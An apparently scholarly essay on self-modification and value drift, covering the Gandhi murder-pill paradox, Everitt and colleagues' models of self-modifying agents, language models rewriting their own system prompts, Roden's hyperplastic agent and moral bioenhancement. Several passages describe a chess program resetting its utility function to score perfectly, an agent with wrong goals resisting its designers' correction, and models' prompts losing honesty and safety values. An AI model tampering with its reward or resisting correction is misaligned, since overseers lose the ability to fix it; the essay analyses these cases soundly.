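Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for a million dollars. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering him a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. This looks like a good bargain by Gandhi's present values, because he would still be unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to a charity that saves lives. Alexander then imagines offering him another million to take another pill, and repeating the offer after each one.

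Suppose that Gandhi, after sober thought, would accept at most five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. He takes five and has $5 million. But when he considers a sixth, he cares slightly less about pacifism than he did when he set the limit, and 90 per cent now seems safe enough. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming one five points lower, the limit moves to 90, then to 85, then to 80. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left. He consulted his values every time, but each pill changed the values he used to decide about the next.

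Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit in advance to a Schelling point, an arbitrary line that matters because people treat it as the line. Before taking the first pill, Gandhi swears an oath to stop at five. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who is to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Parfit's young Russian does much the same when he signs away his estates and puts his wife in charge of the document. At 95 per cent, Gandhi will wish he could move the line to 90, but his friend will already have the possessions.

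The forfeit works only if the later Gandhi would mind it by his own standards. He would here, because the pills alter only one attitude, and at 95 per cent he is as fond of his possessions as ever. An effective forfeit would be harder to arrange with radical enhancement, because someone whose interests had all shifted might not mind losing the possessions, or might be clever enough to persuade the friend not to enforce it.

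A Gandhi with perfect foresight could stop without any forfeit. If each version of him will tolerate a total fall of five points but not six, then at 5 per cent he would go down to zero. At 6 per cent he would refuse the next pill, because he foresees that it would lead him to zero, a fall of six points. At 11 per cent he could safely take five pills, knowing that he would stop at 6, but at 12 he would refuse for the same reason. He would stop at every multiple of six, the highest of which is 96. The original Gandhi would therefore take four pills and keep $4 million.

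So the slide into murder happens only if one version after another misjudges what the next will do. People often make this mistake. Alexander describes sitting down to a computer game, intending to be in bed by midnight, then repeatedly allowing himself ten more minutes until the sun comes up. People who enhance themselves in moderate steps could guard against drift by writing down beforehand what would count as going too far and giving someone else the power to enforce that limit.

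### Three kinds of rational agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out Omohundro's informal argument mathematically and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In the paper's model, an agent and its surroundings take turns. With each action, the agent both makes a move in the world and chooses the utility function, or the policy for choosing actions, that it will have on its next turn. The utility function scores each turn between 0 and 1. Each turn counts for less than the one before, by a factor of γ, so the best possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

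The agents differ in how they evaluate a future in which they have changed:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future turn by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts that future as if its present self would go on making all the decisions.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present function, but predicts that its modified self will make the decisions.

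Gandhi is a realistic agent when he refuses the murder pill. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own standards, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by those original standards. It may rewrite itself to think faster, but not in a way that makes it act against its original goals. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some best policy leaves the agent unmodified, which left open whether other best policies could make harmful changes.

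An ignorant agent expects to keep choosing as it does now, even after it modifies itself. Any change, even a disastrous one, therefore looks as good to it as no change, and it might damage itself through carelessness. A teenager makes a similar mistake if she tries heroin once, sure that her present self will decide whether to take it again.

The result for realistic agents is nearly true by definition, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only to situations an agent reaches by its own choices, and it doesn't cover agents that cannot predict the mental effects of their edits. Stability is also desirable only if the agent's values are good, because a realistic agent given the wrong goals would resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

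Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested self-modification in real systems by letting six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. All 54 runs began with a blank prompt. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and they lasted through a hundred rounds of rewriting in the longest run. But in 22 runs, the prompt lost the vocabulary of at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. This is weak evidence about people, because Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts, not how the models behaved, and the training behind each model's dispositions stayed the same.

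Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, looked at performance instead. They gave coding agents short statements of values, such as openness to change or respect for tradition and security. When they let agents revise these statements while working on a programming contest problem, the score differences between the groups shrank to about a third. Most of the revised statements had become specific to the task, more like working notes than a general outlook.

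### Being easy to please

A hedonistic agent can become satisfied without achieving anything. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for making legal moves and winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function so that every situation scores 1. Under the new function, its total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues prove that always making this change is an optimal policy for any hedonistic agent. Afterwards the program has no reason to prefer one chess move to another, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. A realistic program that found the same bug would leave it alone, because a player that is just as satisfied with losing will win fewer games.

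Someone could do this to herself. A violinist who has failed ten auditions might keep practising, or she might take a drug that made her just as happy humming in the kitchen. If she cared only about how satisfied she would be, the drug would be the better choice, and a drug that made her equally satisfied with everything would be better still. After taking that second drug, she would be conscious and perfectly happy but have no reason to do anything in particular, which would make her an automaton in the second sense.

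The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether people care only about how their lives feel. The customer floats in a tank, unaware of being there, while scientists stimulate their brain to make them think they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. He thought people want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made. He also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever kind of person they wished to be. If people refused the tank only because they wanted to be a certain kind of person, they could transform themselves first and then plug in. Nozick thought they would still refuse, because they want to live their own lives and make some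 difference to the world.

The machine deceives its customers about the facts without changing their values, whereas the chess program changes its own values until the facts satisfy them. Someone who hates being fooled might therefore refuse the machine but accept a drug that let them see their life clearly and love it. But neither the machine nor the drug would give the violinist what she wanted, which was to play in an orchestra.

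Some of the reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may be status quo bias. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many preferred to stay. That weakens Nozick's evidence that people care about reality as such. But those who preferred to stay may have been attached to the lives and friends they thought they had, so the result doesn't show that people care only about pleasure.

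The transhumanist David Pearce thinks that people should redesign pleasure. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he predicts that they will edit the genes behind their moods and motives and raise their hedonic set-points, the level of well-being a person tends to return to after good or bad events. Eventually they could make unpleasant experience physically impossible. He considers leaving human nature alone more dangerous than changing it, because evolution disposed people to violence and they now have weapons of mass destruction.

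This need not work like the chess program's trick. In the mathematical models, an agent's choices depend on the differences between outcomes' scores. Adding the same amount to every score preserves these differences, so the agent chooses as before, whereas giving every outcome the same score removes them. Pearce has long argued for lives made up of gradients of well-being, in which even a bad day feels wonderful, though less so than a good one. A violinist with a higher set-point would still rather pass the audition, and she might practise harder if failure no longer crushed her.

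Real feelings may be harder to change so neatly. Pearce describes mice that scientists gave extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice became cleverer, but they also seemed to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might add a gene variant that dulls pain, which could then need its own correction. Pearce expects accidents, and probably personal tragedies, before people master the system.

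Another difficulty, which better engineering would not remove, is that some painful feelings seem to be part of caring about something. A widower with a very high set-point might be cheerful at his wife's funeral and still say, truthfully, that he would much rather she were alive. His ranking of outcomes would be intact, but many people would think he had lost some of his love for her, and before the treatment he might have thought so too.

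### Values that are still forming

Few people have values as clearly defined as those of Gandhi and the chess program. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to state their goals precisely and remove any inconsistencies. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without being better off. Human conflicts are seldom mistakes of that kind. A woman can, without being confused, want both to look after her ageing father and to take a job on another continent. A pill could end the conflict by removing either wish, but each wish gives her a reason to reject the pill that would remove it. She cannot use the rule about present values to decide, because it needs a single ranking, and settling on one would already change what she values.

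People also want their values to improve. Gandhi might take a pill that kept his present values unchanged for life if he feared that somebody would slip the murder pill into his tea. According to Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent built to learn its goals gradually would want to turn itself into one that had stopped learning them. But few twenty-year-olds would take the value-preserving pill, however sure they were of their opinions, because most of them expect to find out more about what matters. Their wish to improve their values is one of their present values, so they can welcome some changes in what they want without accepting every change.

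The rule also requires a forecast of life after the change, and L. A. Paul argues that for some choices no such forecast is possible. In *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, they love it, and they say no human could understand what it is like. You can't calculate how good vampire life would be for you, and your friends' enthusiasm may only mean that becoming a vampire makes people like being one. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

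That cannot be the only question, since Gandhi would certainly discover a new side of himself by taking the murder pill. He has no idea how it would feel to enjoy killing, but he knows enough about what would happen to his victims to refuse the pill. Paul's problem is most serious when people can't know how a change will feel to them, as with Bostrom's posthuman emotions, and less serious when the main effects fall on others, because those are often easier to predict.

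Paul concentrates on a single decision made in ignorance. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people often acquire values by working towards them for years with an imperfect idea of what they are after. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She can't yet listen for love of the music, so she promises herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they stand in for better reasons the student hopes to have later, and that she knows they are inadequate. If she comes to love symphonies, the love is hers partly because she worked to acquire it.

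A pill that made her love symphonies overnight would skip that work. It need not destroy her agency, because she might have chosen it for good reasons and might later examine its effects. But she would lose the chance to discover, while still learning to love symphonies, that they were not what she had hoped, and to turn to jazz instead. An aspirant can test a value while acquiring it, which is an advantage over the pill but doesn't ensure that the value is good. A recruit to a violent gang can aspire to ruthlessness, admire the older members and grow into it by the same kind of effort.

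### Choosing from outside all values

The music student relies on values she already has to reach new ones. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis argued that people with enough power over human nature would have no such values to rely on. He used the name "Tao" for moral principles, such as honesty, mercy, and duties to parents and children, that he found in many civilisations. He thought that nobody could derive these principles from facts. The fact that a sacrifice would preserve society doesn't imply that anyone ought to make it, unless people ought to preserve society. Critics who reject one part of the Tao usually depend on another, as when they dismiss old loyalties for the sake of future generations.

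Lewis then imagined a generation that could use eugenics and psychology to give its descendants any conscience it liked. He called the people in charge the Conditioners. They cannot let their own sense of duty guide them, because they regard duty as something they manufacture and could remove theirs as easily as anyone else's. If they ask why they should care about the future of humanity, any answer will appeal to another value they could remove. Once they have set every value aside, they can act only on their strongest impulse, and their impulses depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would then completely control them, even though they had conquered it. In this report's terms, the Conditioners would be automatons in the second sense.

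The argument is convincing about someone who suspends every value at once. Such a person would have no reason to prefer kindness to cruelty, or even to finish making the choice. But a person can still hold a value that she is able to change. Gandhi's ability to take the murder pill gives him no reason to doubt that murder is wrong. A Conditioner who knew how to delete her compassion could still be compassionate, and would then have compassionate reasons for keeping it. She also doesn't have to stop trusting a feeling because she knows what causes it, just as parents who learn that hormones strengthen their love for a new baby go on loving the baby.

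She could also revise her values one at a time, judging each by the others. Someone generous to his friends but callous towards strangers may come to see, through his sense of fairness, that his callousness is wrong. Years later, his affection for particular people may lead him to see that his fairness has become cold. He relies on some of his values throughout. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others, and the comparison applies equally well to values.

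Lewis accepted this kind of change. He contrasted a man who advises us to grow our own vegetables, since we like them fresh, with a man who tells us to throw away our bread and try bricks and centipedes. Only the first man's advice appeals to a taste we already have. Lewis objected to people who claim to invent values from nothing, which a cautious self-modifier need not do.

However, revising values from within does not prevent the slide into murder. Gandhi did the same, since the values he had left at each step approved of the next pill. The problem was that the money gave him a reason to *have* less aversion to killing, but no reason to think killing was less bad. The man who grew kinder to strangers could explain the change to his younger self by pointing out that strangers suffer as his friends do. Gandhi at 40 per cent could point only to $60 million and whatever good the charities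 had done with it. That might explain why he took the pills, but not why anyone should share his new view of murder.

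## An agent that can rewrite any part of its own mind

Gandhi could refuse the murder pill because he knew what it would do. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), the philosopher David Roden imagines an agent that could alter anything in its own mind. He argues that, unlike Gandhi, this agent could not work out beforehand what it would believe or want as a result.

Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its power to make more changes. In his example, the taste of milk brings back an agent's unpleasant memories. A human being might need hours of therapy to break the association, but a hyperplastic agent can find the groups of neurons behind the memories and disconnect them from the taste of milk. It could change any other memory, belief or preference just as directly. Its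 brain need not be biological, because Roden uses "brain" for whatever parts of the agent do its thinking and perceiving and control its behaviour. He got the idea from Omohundro's work on self-improving machines that protect their goals.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

Roden's argument depends on anomalous monism, a theory that the philosopher Donald Davidson set out in *Mental Events* (1970). The theory is monist because it holds that all events, including thoughts and decisions, are physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, govern thoughts as such. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, the theory covers beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, but not pains or tickles.

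Davidson began with three principles that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. The blood caused her belief, so a strict law must cover the two events, but the third principle seems to rule that law out. Davidson's solution was that a law applies to events only when they are described in the right terms. If an explosion destroys a bridge and is the most newsworthy event of the day, then the day's most newsworthy event destroyed the bridge, even though no law of nature is about newsworthiness. Similarly, Helen's belief also has a physical description, and the strict law uses that description.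 Davidson thought that only physics could supply strict laws, so he concluded that any mental event that causes or results from a physical event must itself be physical.

Davidson supported the third principle with examples such as a man who believes there is life on Mars. If the man answers "yes" when asked, his answer is evidence of the belief only if he noticed the question, understood it and meant to reply. These are also mental states, so the belief has not been defined purely by behaviour. People work out what someone believes by looking for an interpretation that makes reasonable sense of everything that person says and does, and they revise it as they learn more. If Helen calmly laid the table for two, her friends might decide that she had never believed Justin was dead. Reasonableness plays no such part in working out the charge on an electron. Davidson thought that mental and physical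 concepts are applied by such different standards that no strict law could connect them.

### From no laws to no use for beliefs

Roden supposes that Davidson was right and applies the theory to the hyperplastic agent. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Each of the agent's mental states is also a physical state, so the agent can change any of them by making physical changes.
2. It does not make these changes at random. It has an "Agenda", Roden's name for the list of things it wants its changes to achieve, besides staying alive and hyperplastic.
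3. If the Agenda mentioned beliefs and desires, the agent would have to infer from each planned physical change what it would believe and desire afterwards.
4. No strict laws connect physical changes with mental results, so it cannot infer this from laws.
5. It cannot rely on past experience either. Rough regularities hold for creatures whose basic design stays much the same, but this agent's design keeps changing.
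6. It cannot even assume that its present beliefs will last. A human being can expect to go on believing something until contrary evidence turns up, but one of the agent's changes might delete the belief whatever the evidence.
7. Beliefs and desires are therefore useless to the agent for planning changes or predicting its own conduct, and useless to everyone else for predicting it.

The Agenda would have to describe states that the agent could reliably infer from its physical structure, in a vocabulary quite unlike the one people use about themselves. Humans could not interpret the agent, because interpretation starts by assuming that the other party's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. Roden concludes that nobody, including the agent, would have any use for the idea that it had beliefs, but he does not conclude that it would have none.

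His own example fits badly with this conclusion. The agent disconnected some neurons because it disliked certain memories, so it must have known which neurons were involved and how it would feel about milk afterwards. If steps 4 and 5 are right, it could have known neither, and might have lost its fondness for cheese instead of changing how it felt about milk.

### What the agent would keep

A hyperplastic agent is an agent by definition, so the argument cannot show that radical self-modification destroys agency in every sense. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), Roden explains that he means a minimal kind of agency, which he measures by functional autonomy. This is roughly a system's capacity to maintain itself by using the world around it. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. Rational autonomy is more demanding, because it requires the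 ability to reflect on one's own conduct and answer for it by principles shared with a community. A hyperplastic agent could have more functional autonomy than any human and still have no rational autonomy.

An agent needs something close to rational autonomy to act for reasons that it weighs and accepts as its own, so without that autonomy even a capable agent would be an automaton in the second sense. But Roden's argument concerns prediction and planning, and an agent might still have reasons for what it does between one change and the next. A man who gets drunk every evening can go to the bank at noon for a good reason, but he cannot predict what he will want at midnight, so he cannot sensibly promise to be somewhere then. The hyperplastic agent would always be in that position. It could not usefully make a promise or a resolution, and much of what people call running their own lives consists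 of carrying decisions over from one day to the next.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, compares how much of their own workings humans and machines can know and control. People can describe their goals and strategies fairly well but have little access to the brain processes that carry them out. Roden's agent would have the opposite problem. A smoker who wants to quit knows what she wants to change but cannot find it in her brain, whereas the agent could find every connection but not know which of them made it want to smoke. Even people have only part of the self-knowledge that the agent would lack. Koch cites a 2005 experiment in which participants explained choices they had not made.

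Many philosophers, including Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, have held that serious agency consists in taking part in shared practices with norms. On their view, as Roden acknowledges, a hyperplastic agent is a contradiction in terms. He replies that this view would exclude nearly all nonhuman animals, and that it relies on competent interpreters to decide what counts as a practice without explaining what makes an interpreter competent. These are reasonable objections, but the Agenda is a problem for Roden's own view. If the agent keeps changing itself until it satisfies everything on a list, an observer could fairly say that it wants what is on the list, even if every item is a voltage. Its Agenda would then be much like a desire, and useful for predicting what it will do.

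Roden presents hyperplasticity as "an ideal limit" that nothing in a world like ours may be able to reach. He uses it to suggest that human ideas about agency may not apply far outside human conditions. His earlier paper *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010) raises a moral problem based on this possibility. If ideas such as autonomy and responsibility did not apply to some posthumans, nobody could judge their lives in advance. Yet people who promote enhancement have a duty to consider what their policies might produce, so they seem obliged to evaluate lives they cannot evaluate, which Roden calls the posthuman impasse. The impasse is only partial, because people could still judge what such beings would do to everyone else, just as Gandhi could judge what a murderer would do to his victims.

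### Small changes and copies

Davidson allowed for more knowledge than Roden's conclusion does. He wrote that if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, this is often a good reason to expect roughly the same in other cases. His theory excludes only strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that believing oneself pregnant causes people to stop smoking, which is true enough to be useful despite many exceptions. In 2018 Roden called it a modest assumption that mental life depends on the body's physical state but cannot be inferred from it. This is a much stronger claim than Davidson's, which was only that nobody can infer mental life from physical states by strict laws.

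So Roden's argument relies heavily on step 5, the claim that past regularities fail for a being whose design keeps changing. How badly they fail depends on how fast the design changes. An agent that can make its changes as small as it likes could alter one connection, then find out what difference that made before altering another. Nearly everything it knew about itself before each change would still be true. After ten thousand such changes it might hardly resemble its original self, but it would have kept its self-knowledge up to date, as teenagers do while their bodies and moods change. Step 5 is convincing about an agent that redesigns most of its mind overnight, but an agent with that power could choose to change gradually instead.

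The agent could also test a change on a copy of itself. Davidson thought that people discover one another's beliefs by interpreting what they say and do, which requires no laws connecting brains with minds. So the agent could alter the copy, prevent it from altering itself further, and talk to it for a week. Roden would object that any pattern in a hyperplastic agent's behaviour might disappear the next time it changed itself, but the copy would not be hyperplastic during that week. A week might still be too short to reveal a rare but disastrous effect. A copy that could hold a conversation might also have views about what should happen to it after the test.

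Anomalous monism itself may be false. Davidson admitted that he had no proof of its third principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds gaps in the main attempts to argue for it better. One attempt relies on the fact that each belief depends on many others. But Davidson conceded that measurements of length and weight also form interdependent systems, and he thought strict laws governed those. Another relies on the fact that generalisations about people need endless qualifications. But so does the generalisation that striking a match lights it, and a strict law may still underlie each case.

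Davidson also held that two events cannot differ mentally if they are alike in every physical respect, which philosophers call supervenience. This seems to imply the kind of law he denied, since anything physically identical to Helen's belief, surroundings included, would have to be the same belief. He suggested in one place that such connections hold only when other things are equal, which would make his position consistent but leaves it unclear how firmly the mental depends on the physical. If strict laws connecting brains and minds do exist, a hyperplastic agent that knew them would be better off than Gandhi, because it could work out the label for any change it was considering.

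### What has to stay fixed

An agent worried about losing track of itself might leave a core part of its mind unmodified and use it to understand the rest. It could check that the core was physically unchanged. But Davidson held that what a belief is about depends on its place among the person's other beliefs, and this makes a small core unreliable. Suppose the core contains a commitment to keep promises to friends. If the agent revises its idea of friendship until only its own copies count as friends, the commitment will have changed even though the core is physically the same. To prevent this, the core would have to include a large share of the agent's concepts, and an agent that kept so much of itself fixed would live rather like an unusually adaptable human.

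Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues mathematically that self-modification requires something to stay unchanged, because otherwise there is no definite thing that has changed. He represents a mind's activity by three operations. U updates the system, D tells its parts apart, and R uses D's distinctions to produce the system's description of itself. If UD = DU, meaning the order of the two operations makes no difference, the update leaves those distinctions intact. Similarly, redecorating a house doesn't change the list of its rooms, but moving the walls makes an earlier list wrong.

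In what Perrier calls weak self-modification, the system keeps some identifying structure that none of the three operations disturbs. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs every part that D distinguishes. For a system in state *s*, its description of itself after the update (RU*s*) then generally differs from the updated version of its old description (UR*s*). Perrier concludes that a system's values and commitments could then lose the fixed basis they depended on.

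That could happen, but changing every part does not guarantee it. Suppose a mind has four parts, and each update swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Every part moves, so this counts as strong self-modification, but the first two parts still form the same pair. Similarly, a company's departments would survive if all the staff exchanged jobs within their own departments. So a thorough change might preserve what identifies a mind, depending on how the changes fit together. Perrier also notes that existing programs that rewrite themselves leave some of their evaluative or representational structure fixed.

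Koch considers what happens when an agent changes the standard by which it judges changes. Disconnecting the bad memories from milk is a shallower change, since it alters only one response. Changing how the agent learns from any bad experience goes deeper and is riskier, because a mistake there could damage its ability to notice later mistakes. The deepest change is to what the agent counts as an improvement, and the agent needs some standard for approving that change. If it uses the old standard, the change is justified only by that standard. If it uses a third, it has to explain why that one should decide.

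Koch concludes that any guarantee about self-modification depends on a standard that stays fixed while the agent makes the judgement. This includes a test on a copy, because the original judges the results by the standard it already has. Human beings judge their own changes in the same way, so this dependence is less worrying than it may seem. A country can likewise amend its constitution by following the existing procedure, even when it is changing that procedure. But a standard that stays fixed during each decision can still shift between decisions. Gandhi's reluctance to kill stayed the same while he considered each pill, but taking one pill after another could still have removed it entirely.

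### Guilt on a dial

Roden compares hyperplasticity with the "semantic apocalypse" in R. Scott Bakker's thriller *Neuropath*, the point at which science, having removed meaning from the rest of nature, removes persons as well. Much cruder control over one's own mind could also cause trouble. The people in Bakker's short story *Crash Space* (2015), published in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, can adjust their own emotions, but an emotion cannot restrain someone who can turn it off. Unlike the problem Roden's agent faces, this one can arise even when an adjustment does exactly what they expect.

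Guilt influences people partly because they cannot end it at will. A woman who has cheated a friend feels bad, and the easiest way to feel better may be to apologise. If she could adjust her guilt directly, she could reduce it instead. She would then feel less guilty about having done so and have less reason not to do it again. Concern for the future could disappear in the same way. A man might reduce his for one reckless evening and, no longer caring much about tomorrow, see no point in restoring it. Unlike Gandhi, who had to be paid a million dollars for each pill, these people would need no payment, because each step makes the next more attractive.

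The process could also run in reverse, with anger leading someone to turn down their self-control, which would let the anger grow. People have always managed their feelings to some extent, as patients do when they stay in the dentist's chair. Because the brain limited how much they could change their feelings, they never needed to restrain their desire to change them. A dial would remove that limit without replacing it.

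In a postscript to the story, Bakker uses the term "crash space" for problems that people's usual tools seem to suit but fail to solve. He argues that the emotions and habits of thought that guide human lives work only in conditions fairly similar to those they developed in. For example, "one person, one vote" is a fair rule as long as nobody can split into a million people the day before an election and merge again the day after. Similarly, asking yourself whether you would feel guilty after an action is a useful test of it only if you can't choose whether you feel guilty.

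A story about how moral judgement might collapse does not show that it would. Some people would use the dial well, for instance to stop feeling guilty about a death they could not have prevented. Others might turn off their guilt but still believe they had done wrong, and that belief could be enough to make them turn the guilt back on. How often this happened would depend on how much moral judgement relies on feeling, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. A day's delay before each new setting took effect would protect people from decisions they made when drunk or furious, but it would not protect someone who had calmly decided that life would be easier without guilt and still thought so the next morning.

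## Moral enhancement and the machine that prevents wrongdoing

The dial in Bakker's story lets people turn their consciences down. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to strengthen conscience instead, by genetic and other biological means, which they call moral bioenhancement. Elsewhere they imagine a computer that stops people from committing murder by changing their minds for them. Critics fear that interventions like these would turn people into automatons in the second sense, who behave well but do not act for their own reasons. The two interventions work so differently that the critics could be right about only one of them.

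### More sympathy

Persson and Savulescu point out that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, and they doubt that traditional moral education is enough to stop someone from doing so. In 2008 they argued that if safe and effective moral enhancements ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory. They thought it was much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good, and gave the example of the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes.

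The bioethicist John Harris became their most persistent critic. Harris (2010) replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that a rescue can be just as quick. In December 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. The example corrects an exaggeration, but a rescuer can act only if he happens to be on the flight the bomber chose.

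In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) propose strengthening people's motives. Suppose a woman believes she ought to give money to the world's poorest people but always finds something she would rather buy. She doesn't need another argument, because she already believes she should give. Persson and Savulescu would say that she feels too little sympathy to act on that belief. They want to make people capable of feeling more sympathy in response to reasons for it. Since sympathy is always for somebody's suffering, a drug that clouded her awareness of the suffering could not enhance her sympathy. She would also still need good judgement, because people tend to sympathise too much with suffering in front of them and too little with suffering far away.

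Their crude example is making men more like women, who they think generally have a greater capacity for sympathy. People don't generally think women are less free than men because of this.

### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his main objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that even God could not have made falling impossible while leaving people free. He holds that people need freedom to get from knowing what is good to doing it. If they could only do good, doing it would not be a choice, and "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He does not object to improving people through a good upbringing, a wide education or better thinking in general.

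Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, distinguishes two kinds of freedom in this objection: freedom of action (the freedom to do something) and freedom of choice (the freedom to decide what to do). In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, Alex, a violent young man, undergoes a therapy that makes him sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention, so he cannot carry it out. He has lost freedom of action, but his motives may be as bad as ever. If the therapy had changed his feelings so that he never decided to be violent, it would have restricted his freedom of choice. Moral bioenhancement is closer to this second therapy but milder, because stronger sympathy makes cruelty less tempting without ruling it out.

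Very strong sympathy might still make some acts unthinkable. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, reply that a good upbringing does the same. A well-educated person would never seriously consider killing a rival, and Aristotle thought truly virtuous people were not even tempted to do wrong, but nobody thinks such people are less free than murderers. They also describe Jane, who has a dollar to spend in a shop with ninety-nine items and buys chocolate. She would be no freer if the shop also stocked rat poison, because she has no use for it.

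Jane is an easy case because she never wanted the poison. If she had wanted it badly yesterday and somebody had drugged her overnight to remove the desire, it would be less obvious that she was as free as before. The comparison with upbringing is more convincing. A well-educated person cannot bring herself to kill her rival because she sees what it would do to him, which is unlike being paralysed. Harris's remark about doing what you must is true of someone whose body or mind is controlled by a force unrelated to their reasons, but not of a mother who says she must go to her crying baby, or of Gandhi, whose refusal of the murder pill is just as admirable even though he could hardly have accepted it.

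An enhanced person might even have more options. Diéguez and Véliz imagine a woman whose rival is making her life impossible. She thinks her only options are to leave the city or kill her rival. With less hatred and fear, she might find killing unthinkable but realise she could make amends or change her rival's mind.

### Feelings and reasons

In a later paper, which Diéguez and Véliz quote, Harris complains that such interventions are "designed to bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes". His earlier discussion of racism shows why this worries him. He thinks disliking a racial group is seldom a brute reaction like an aversion to spiders. It usually depends on false beliefs and reckless generalisations, which education can correct. Drugs that reduced aversions might also weaken ones people ought to have, such as a strong aversion to someone who tortures those they love.

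But some feelings get in the way of reasoning, and reducing them could help. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas, another defender of moral enhancement, concedes that a treatment that gave someone a powerful desire to donate to charity might restrict that person's true self. He contrasts it with a treatment that reduced the emotional biases in someone's moral reasoning, or the temptation to act against their sincere judgement. The woman who keeps failing to give to the poor might welcome the second treatment.

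Diéguez and Véliz cite a 2015 experiment with 60 Dutch students, in which electrical stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex reduced bias in their responses to Moroccan names. The stimulation gave the students no new arguments, so in one sense it bypassed reasoning. But it seems to have improved their control over reactions driven by stereotypes. Diéguez and Véliz admit that a single study cannot refute Harris. A temporary change in how students respond to names also falls far short of treating a Moroccan neighbour fairly.

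In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that changes like these count as moral improvement. Sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would say that it had made the attacker a better person. Changing feelings is not enough either. Whiskey can give people courage, but they may use it in a bad cause, and ecstasy can make people compassionate, but they may then favour those nearby over distant people who need help more. On many accounts of morality, people also have to act for the right reasons. If someone helps a stranger because the stranger is in need, they should not have had the same motive to help if the stranger had been fine. Philosophers who judge conduct by its results may be satisfied with less, but Sparrow expects Kantians and virtue ethicists to insist on the right reasons.

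Persson and Savulescu's definition largely meets his standard, because it requires that sympathy respond to reasons. But defining such a drug does not show that anyone could make it. The woman who wants to give more would have to feel more sympathy for starving people but not for a charming swindler. A drug that simply multiplied the sympathy she already felt would make her more generous, but it would also make her easier to cheat unless her judgement was already good.

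### The God Machine

Even an ideal drug of this kind might not remove the danger that led Persson and Savulescu to propose it. If one person with an engineered smallpox virus could kill most of humanity, making nearly everyone kinder would not be enough. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris accuses them of first wanting enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody did such a thing, then changing their position and speaking only of improving motives. They reply in *Enharrisment* (2016) that they were discussing both moral enhancement, which need not reduce freedom, and other interventions, which do reduce it and are not moral enhancements. Those interventions might still be justified, they argue, because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being.

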